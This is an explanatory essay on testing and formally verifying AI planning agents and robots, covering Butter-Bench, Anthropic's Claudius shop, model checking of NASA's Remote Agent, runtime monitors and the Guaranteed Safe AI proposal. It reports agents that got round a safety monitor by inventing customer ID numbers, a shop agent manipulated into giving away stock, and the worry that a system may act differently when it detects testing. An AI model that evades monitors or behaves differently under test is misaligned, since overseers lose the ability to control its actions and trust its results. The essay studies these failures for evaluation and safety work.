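Many developers ask a language model whether a plan is good. Hao and colleagues warn that fluent descriptions can mislead the model, and that it can miss a broken link between steps that each sound reasonable. Two earlier results support this concern. Adding a critic to online planning agents hardly reduced their forbidden actions, and EOCV's vision-language model often misjudged the results of completed actions.

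A judge's mistakes distort success rates in a predictable way if they are the same for every system. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of plans that work and 20% of plans that don't. If a share p of the plans work, the judge will accept

0.95p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.75p

A system whose plans work 10% of the time will appear to succeed 27.5% of the time, and one whose plans work 90% of the time will appear to succeed 87.5%. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 60.

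A judge can also rank systems wrongly if one describes its plans more persuasively than another. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of working plans from either system. System A's plans work 60% of the time, and its descriptions are so persuasive that the judge also accepts half of its failing plans. System B's plans work 70% of the time, but its descriptions are plain, and the judge accepts only 10% of its failing plans. The judge will accept 77% of A's plans and about 70% of B's, so it will rank the worse system higher.

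Errors also build up when one learned model judges the output of another. *WorldEval* uses Gemini 2.0 to decide whether the robot in a generated video has succeeded, so either the video or the verdict may be wrong. Choromanski and colleagues avoided errors from a model judge by using human judges, although they plan to automate this step as well. An easy safeguard is to have people judge a random sample of the runs the model has judged, and measure how often the model's verdicts are wrong for each system.

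### An office robot that delivers butter

Real trials don't rely on a model of the room, but they make it harder to tell why a plan failed. If a gripper misses a cup, the robot may have had an outdated position for it, chosen a poor grip or moved too late. Gao and colleagues point out that identifying the cause requires evidence from each part of the system.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the AI testing company Andon Labs, made this easier by using a very simple robot, a small wheeled base with a camera, a map and a tray, but no arms. Navigation software handled most of the movement, so the trial mainly tested the language model that chose what to do next. The robot had to deliver butter to somebody in an office. The researchers tested the whole delivery as well as five smaller tasks within it. Each language model attempted each task five times, and three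 people attempted the tasks by remote control with the same tools. The table gives success rates for the three best models and for the people.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.1 (%) | GPT-5 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the exit | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Identify the bag that contains butter | 40 | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
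| Wait until the user has taken the butter | 20 | 20 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Make the whole delivery | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 37 | 30 | 95 |

Individual entries are very uncertain. For two successes in five runs, a 95% interval for the true rate is about 5% to 85%. The gap between people and models is too large and consistent to be chance, but the order of the models could easily change in another round.

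The failures had several causes. In route planning, models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the target and ignored the walls. Other failures came from not waiting for the user, which is partly a social skill. Grok 4, for example, announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have replied.

The robot had trouble with stairs for three different reasons. At first, the researchers had not told the model that the robot had wheels, so it tried to drive down the stairs. After they added this fact, the model began to avoid stairs but often couldn't tell them from ramps. On one occasion, it tried to move closer to take a picture and warn people about the stairs, but controlled the robot so poorly that it drove over the edge. Seeing only that the robot had fallen would not be enough to tell whether its instructions,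 its vision or its steering needed correcting.

A successful trial can overstate a model's planning ability. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues put this down to luck, because after several failed attempts the robot had drifted round a corner and ended up close enough to the kitchen to finish. The scoring could also penalise caution. In one run, Claude tentatively identified the bag that held the butter, tried to get a better view, got lost and gave no answer, which counted as a failure.

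The models in this trial are more than a year old, so their scores don't measure what current models can do. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes Anthropic as attributing its models' recent progress in robotics to "much more general scaling" rather than to a special effort to improve it. Newer models would probably score higher, but testers would still need to find out which part failed.

### A shop run by Claude

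Anthropic and Andon Labs also had versions of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, called Claudius, found products, set prices and dealt with customers, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money in the first phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared in a second phase, which used newer models and better tools.

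In the first phase, the agent tended to answer requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. One of the most useful changes in the second phase was a fixed procedure in its instructions, which required it to research both before replying. Prices rose and waits grew longer, but the offers were more realistic.

A second agent, which acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions, was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic points out that both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. A language model that criticises its own plans has the same problem.

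It is hard to tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the experiment, and by then its staff had also begun to tire of asking for discounts. A real trial like this can show that the whole arrangement improved, but isolating the effect of one change would require a controlled comparison between two shops that differed only in that change.

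Many of the remaining failures involved people or the law. An employee claimed, without evidence, that his whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. The agent accepted the claim and announced that a human colleague was the new head of the business. On another occasion, both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for a later month, until somebody told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts.

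### Newer trials and the causes of failure

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Its San Francisco store, run by a Claude-based agent called Luna, had $60,000 left of its original $100,000 by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), which draws on reports by journalists who went there. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Willison (2026) writes that another agent, at a café in Stockholm, ordered so many odd things that the staff put them on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

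Different failures call for different remedies, and a better planner would have prevented only some of them.

| Main cause | What happened | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, then suggested an oven in which they would probably have exploded (Willison). | A check of preconditions, if the model of the kitchen listed its equipment |
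| Perception | Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it (Slashdot). | Better image recognition, or a lasting record of the clerk's correction |
| Memory | Luna had written a policy for its staff, then forgot it (Stan). | A tool that retrieves the policy before every decision about staff |
| Other people | Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about a vote (Anthropic). | A rule that claims of this kind need proof |

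The amount of human help also affects what a trial can show. Andon Labs stepped in regularly during its earlier experiments, yet its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit. One clerk at the San Francisco store told a journalist that it was almost as if he were running the shop while an AI kept a checklist. If staff quietly correct or ignore bad instructions, the results reflect the agent and its staff together, and the same agent might get worse results with less careful staff.

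Large task totals can hide the same uncertainty. In November 2026, six humanoid robots completed 1,730 tasks in 24 hours at a Shanghai convenience store. Two of the robots failed their assessments after difficulties with cleaning and stock, according to Tech Times UK's *Even Robots Can Get Fired as Two Humanoid Workers Fail* (2026). AgiBot, which made the robots, reported the total, and 683 of the tasks were greeting or serving customers. Łysoń (2026), in *Sześć humanoidów trafiło do sklepu*, asks how much of the work the robots did independently. The total does not give a success rate without the number of attempts and human interventions.

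### Layered testing on EO-1

The problem was harder for NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite because nobody could visit it for repairs. In 2003 and 2004, NASA's engineers gave it software that could analyse the satellite's images, detect an event such as a volcanic eruption, and plan another observation without waiting for instructions from the ground.

The engineers ran most software tests against a simulated spacecraft on ordinary computers, where they could easily try many combinations of conditions. They ran fewer on test machines that closely resembled the satellite's own computer, because those machines were scarce and slow. On the satellite itself, they introduced the software's abilities gradually. It first analysed images, then carried out plans that the planner had produced on the ground, and finally planned on board.

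They also expected the tests to miss some faults. Leaving an instrument on for too long could overheat it, so there were several separate safeguards against this. Operators checked that every command to switch it on had a matching command to switch it off. The planning model included the time limit, the program that carried out the plan monitored how long the instrument had been on, and the satellite's original protection software could shut it down. A mistake in the planning model alone would therefore not have destroyed the instrument. But if every safeguard had used the same wrong time limit, they would all have failed.

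### Trials only cover the conditions tried

A long record of success with particular customers, rooms and months is little evidence of how an agent will do with others. Anthropic's staff had been trying for many months to trick Claudius, the agent running a shop in their office, and had begun to slow down. Anthropic then put the shop in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, where, according to Slashdot, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock. More months in the original office might never have revealed how badly it would do in the newsroom.

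Developers usually widen the test conditions in stages, so that each new kind of failure happens while little is at stake. The newsroom trial exposed a serious weakness at a cost of hundreds of dollars, whereas the San Francisco store, with a three-year lease and a larger budget, used up $40,000 in about five months. Claudius also had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. At the store, Andon Labs employs the workers directly and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026), which protects them from some of the agent's mistakes.

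This is a good reply only if a poor result can stop the next stage. Anthropic opened shops in New York and London because its employees there felt left out, although Claudius could not yet reliably make a profit on even the most popular items. This did little harm because the shops sold snacks. For a robot that handles food or medicine, someone should decide beforehand what result would justify moving from one kitchen to ten. Each step should also change as few things as possible, so that a new failure is easier to explain.

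Each stage also has to last long enough for its failures to appear. If the robot contaminates a cup, the person who drinks from it may not fall ill for several days. A company that expands from one kitchen to a hundred after two successful days could have the same fault in all of them before the first complaint.

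## Formal proofs and the world models they depend on

Even a long series of trials covers only the runs carried out. Formal verification mathematically proves that a system follows a rule on every run that a model of the system allows. A plan validator such as VAL also works from a model, but it checks a single sequence of actions. A robot that retries after a miss, or chooses a cupboard based on what it sees, can follow many sequences.

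### Rules about the whole run

An ordinary PDDL goal describes only the final state, but owners often care about what happens on the way there. In Quartey's example, a robot has to carry a book to the sofa while staying out of part of the room. The goal "book on sofa" leaves out the forbidden area, so a plan that crosses it would pass.

Temporal logic can express such requirements. One widely used version, linear temporal logic (LTL), adds time operators to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and U means "until".

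| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G (finished → cupboard closed) | At every moment, if the robot has finished, the cupboard is closed. |
| G (cupboard open → F cupboard closed) | Whenever the cupboard is open, it is closed at some later moment. |
| (not holding cup) U (gripper clean) | The gripper becomes clean at some point, and the robot doesn't hold the cup before then. |

The first formula expresses the rule "never leave the cupboard open after the task". The original cup plan breaks it, because the robot finishes with the door open. The second formula is easier to satisfy, because it still holds if the robot leaves the door open and the owner closes it an hour later.

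### Model checking

Suppose the cup robot runs this program:

1. Open the cupboard.
2. Try to take the cup, up to two times.
3. After a successful attempt, put the cup on the table, push the cupboard shut and report success.
4. After two misses, report failure.

VAL would pass the plan "open, take, put, close", even with "cupboard closed" added to the goal. But the program allows three different runs:

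| Run | Cupboard at the end |
|---|---|
| Open, take, put, close | Closed |
| Open, miss, take, put, close | Closed |
| Open, miss, miss, report failure | Open |

The third run breaks the rule because the programmer forgot to close the cupboard after a failure. A model checker is a program that searches for such runs. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe one called SPIN, which works roughly like this:

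1. Turn the opposite of the rule into a small program that detects violations. For the cupboard rule, it looks for a moment when the robot has finished and the cupboard is open.
2. Run this detector alongside the model, beginning from the starting state.
3. Follow every possible next step, but don't explore the same combination of states twice.
4. If the detector finds a violation, print the steps that led to it.
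5. If nothing is left to explore, no run in the model breaks the rule.

In this case, SPIN would print the third run. If the programmer adds an instruction to close the cupboard before reporting failure, the search finds no violation, and the rule holds on every run in the model.

This method can cover infinitely many runs. If the robot could retry without limit, its runs could be any length, but they would all pass through the same few states. To check a rule that something must eventually happen, the checker looks for a loop in which the system could stay forever without it happening.

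### The chance of breaking a rule

Suppose each attempt to take the cup misses with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and the cupboard door swings open again after 2% of pushes. The repaired program breaks the rule on some runs, so an ordinary model checker rejects it. A probabilistic model checker calculates how likely those runs are.

| Program | Chance of leaving the cupboard open |
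|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3% |
| Repaired | 2% |
| Repaired, with a second push if the door swings open | 0.02² = 0.04% |

The last figure assumes that the two pushes are independent.

Often the modeller knows only a range. If the door swings open after at most 2% of pushes, the checker returns 2% as an upper bound for the repaired program. In a probabilistic version of temporal logic called PCTL, the corresponding requirement is

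P≥0.98 [G (finished → cupboard closed)]

which means that the rule holds with a probability of at least 98%.

The modeller may not know how likely people are to act in a given way. For example, a child might open the cupboard at any moment. The checker can assume nothing about when the child will act and calculate the worst case, in which the child opens the door as soon as the robot finishes. The upper bound on the probability of failure is then 100%, which is correct but useless. To lower this bound, the modeller has to assume something about the child's behaviour.

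### The Remote Agent

NASA's Remote Agent was software that planned a spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. In April and May 1997, two years before Remote Agent flew, Havelund and colleagues used SPIN to check part of the Executive, the component that carried out the plans. One of their rules was that whenever a condition that a task depends on fails, the system must eventually notify that task. This rule has the same form as the second cupboard formula.

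They found five errors. Four were concurrency errors, which occur only when tasks running at the same time interrupt each other at an unlucky moment, and the fifth made the program do some work twice. The programmers thought that testing would probably not have found them. In one of the concurrency errors, a monitoring program could miss a warning:

1. The program checks whether anything has changed. Nothing has, so it decides to sleep until the next signal.
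2. Before it falls asleep, another task signals a change.
3. The program goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already come.

The researchers suggested preventing interruptions between the check and the wait.

On 17 May 1999, the Remote Agent took control of the Deep Space 1 spacecraft. It had achieved 70% of its objectives by the next morning, when engineers noticed that it had not carried out a command. Two tasks in the Executive had deadlocked, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The cause was the same kind of gap between a check and a wait, but in a different part of the Executive. The deadlock had not shown up in more than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground.

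The engineers found the cause that day, and the software completed its remaining objectives that Friday. They wrote a fix, but the mission team didn't send it to the spacecraft because it hadn't been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur.

Over the following weekend, Havelund's group tried to find the fault independently, knowing only that it involved communication between two processes. One team picked out about 700 suspicious lines of code and gave them to a second team without revealing where it suspected a fault. The second team built a model of that code, and by Sunday morning the model checker had found the deadlock. Both teams had noticed the resemblance to the 1997 error, which helped them narrow the search.

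The 1997 check could not have prevented the deadlock because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check ended. The check was also meant as a trial of the method, so the team lacked the resources to cover the whole Executive. The case is good evidence that model checking can find serious errors that testing misses, but a proof about one part of a program doesn't cover code added later.

The model may also omit errors that are in the program. In 1997, the researchers spent six weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a 500-line model, and about one week checking it. They did not prove that their simplifications preserved every error.

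Their 1999 model limited the number of states by resetting a counter of events to zero after every third event, so three new events would look the same as none. A later tool replaced the counters with statements such as "these two counts are equal". When the tool could not determine whether a statement was true, the checker tried both possibilities.

A model made this way, called a sound overapproximation, allows every run of the original program and perhaps some extra ones. If no run in the model breaks a rule, no run of the program does either, but a violation in the model may be a false alarm.

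### What verifiers can handle now

Agents that plan with language models are harder to verify than the Executive, because they often decide what to do while they run. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce rules for such agents. It reports that existing verified systems handle plans of about 5 to 30 actions. Repairing a large piece of software can take hundreds of actions, which is too many for exhaustive model checking.

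| When the check happens | What it can cover | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run, on a fixed workflow | Every path through the workflow | The agent must not invent new steps. |
| Before the run, on a complete plan | Rules about order and timing | The number of states grows too quickly for long plans. |
| During the run | Plans that the agent makes as it goes | The check covers one action or a few steps ahead. |

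Checks on fixed workflows are fast. The tool AgentProof checked workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second. Of the 18 workflows it examined, 27% had structural defects and 55% broke a rule about human approval.

ProbGuard monitors an agent while it runs. It uses past runs to estimate how the agent moves between states, and warns when a violation becomes likely. It reduced unsafe behaviour by about 65% in household agents, which still completed 80.4% of their tasks. In driving tests, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms. Because its estimates come from past runs, they may be wrong in new situations.

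Blocking an agent's unsafe actions doesn't ensure that it completes its task safely. In one study of customer-service agents, a monitor blocked up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer ID numbers. Dantas and colleagues call this the verifier tax. The study used two small open models, and nobody has replicated its figures.

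Another system, Agent-C, has the language model produce a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised rule compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. The studies used different models, so they are only loosely comparable, but an agent plausibly does better when it gets a permitted alternative instead of a refusal.

Dantas and colleagues gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The limits on what verifiers can cover are probably more reliable than any of these percentages.

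### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems safety guarantees that cover their effects on the physical world. It argues that testing alone is not enough because testers can't try every input, conditions change after the tests, and a system might detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Their proposal has three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of failure instead of a promise that failure is impossible. It applies to a robot in a real kitchen only if four premises are true:

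1. The world model is adequate for the question.
2. The specification captures the harm that people want to prevent.
3. The proof is sound.
4. The robot in the kitchen matches the system that the verifier checked.

### Whether the world model is adequate

One example in the proposal is a household robot that must help people without harming them. The entry for its world model lists varied homes and tasks, along with constraints on the robot, but doesn't explain how a modeller would cover everything in a home that might matter.

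*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by supporters of the proposal, quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that such proofs will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers verified the design of its onboard software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail.

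In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biology some proposals need is "like a thousand years of progress" away. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but calls them challenging to construct.

Supporters reply that a model can be conservative without being exact. If a machine is safe below 60 degrees, a proof that it stays below 50 is enough, even if nobody can predict the exact temperature. To screen viruses, they suggest checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole body. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

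A conservative model would help the cup robot too. The modeller could specify that any cupboard may stay shut on any attempt, which covers the child lock, paint, broken handles and any other cause without listing them. A verifier could then prove that the robot stops after three pulls and tells the owner, but not that the cup reaches the table, because in this model the door may never open. Conservative models therefore make it easier to prove that a robot avoids certain harms than that it succeeds. Even the proof about stopping would not cover a door that comes off its hinges and falls on someone, unless the model included that possibility.

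People are harder to model conservatively. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours for each person and proving that the system is safe whichever of these behaviours occur. In the case of the child at the cupboard, a wide set made the bound useless, and a narrower one would rely on an assumption that the child might violate. One commenter on the supporters' reply asks how anyone could do this for human psychology. Another comment calls the claim that useful conservative models are feasible "risible".

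The reply accepts part of this objection. It describes the method as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people do, but a better fit for electrical grids and supply chains. A family kitchen seems closer to the first group.

Supporters also want models to state their own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers *n* steps, the system should meet its specification with probability at least

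(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The proof does not provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it from trials or past experience. The guarantee therefore depends on empirical evidence, which its supporters consider insufficient by itself.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model has the advantage of putting them in writing, where other people can challenge them. They argue less convincingly that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. Such an AI may succeed by correcting its mistakes as it goes, and even if its neural network contains an accurate model, people may be unable to inspect it.

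### Whether the specification captures harm

It is fairly easy to write a specification that forbids collisions, but harder to write one that forbids harm, because people don't agree on what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may track it well in normal circumstances but stop doing so once a system is optimized to score well on it. For example, a robot that must leave no dirty cups in view could put them in the cupboard unwashed.

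The reply is that a specification doesn't have to describe everything people want. It can list the states to avoid in one particular setting, and AI tools can look for cases where applying the list gives a surprising result. This works well when engineers already know the dangerous states, such as an overloaded power line. In a kitchen, it would catch only the hazards on its list, as SIMMER's audit does.

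### Proofs written by AI

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software took a lot of specialised work. They expected AI to take over much of this work, and progress since then supports that expectation. According to the reply, success rates on miniF2F, a test of automated theorem proving, rose from 26% to 63% in a year, and AI now produces very large computer-checked proofs.

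Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a separate program checks every step. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, which people can inspect. The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. In mathematics, people broadly agree on which assumptions to start from, but a proof about the cup robot might assume that a cupboard opens when the robot pulls it. The checker would accept a valid proof from that assumption even if the real cupboard had a child lock.

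A faulty model can even make every rule provable. In a tutorial on model checking, Havelund, Pecheur and colleagues (2000) warn that contradictory starting conditions leave a model with no starting state. If the starting conditions require the cupboard to be both open and closed, the model has no runs, so no run can break a rule. When proofs take less work, the modeller can more easily catch this mistake by also having an AI prove that the cup reaches the table on at least one run.

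Dickson argues that the hardest work is writing the model and the specification, before the proof begins. The supporters expect AI to help with this too, by drafting models and finding counterexamples for people to review. That seems plausible, but in ALPSBench, language models were worse at spotting missing conditions than unnecessary ones. Newer language models may do better, but they would still need information about the particular kitchen.

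### Whether the running system matches the proof

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a machine matches the one the proof describes, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. The reply suggests cryptographic authentication, which can tie a proof to a particular system and reveal later changes. The hardware must also resist tampering, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

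Authentication could have shown that the Executive contained unverified code, but it would be less useful for detecting wear. If a robot's gripper loses grip after a year of use, its software can still match the verified version exactly, even though the model no longer describes its fingers accurately.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Because the model may be wrong, supporters want a monitor to compare its predictions with what happens. If the two don't match, the system should stop or hand over to a simpler backup. Stopping isn't always safe, for example when a self-driving car is on a motorway, so the backup has to be able to bring the system to a safe state.

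*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes one such arrangement:

1. A capable but less trusted controller proposes the next action.
2. The system checks whether the backup could still reach a safe state after the next couple of steps.
3. If it could, the capable controller continues. Otherwise, the backup takes over while it still can.

A robot carrying a pan of hot soup might have a backup plan of putting the pan down on the nearest clear surface. It would always have to stay close enough to such a surface. The system would then need a proof about only the next few steps at a time, rather than one about the whole journey in advance. This partly answers the objection that useful guarantees will cover only short periods.

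Dalrymple and colleagues offer a guarantee that depends on the world model, so it makes sense to monitor for evidence that the model is wrong. A commenter on the reply objects that monitoring "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That is a fair objection to anyone who promises certainty about the real world, but this guarantee is conditional.

The check on the backup also relies on a model. If that model lists a wet, sloping worktop as a safe place for the pan, the backup may put the pan of soup there, and it may slide off.
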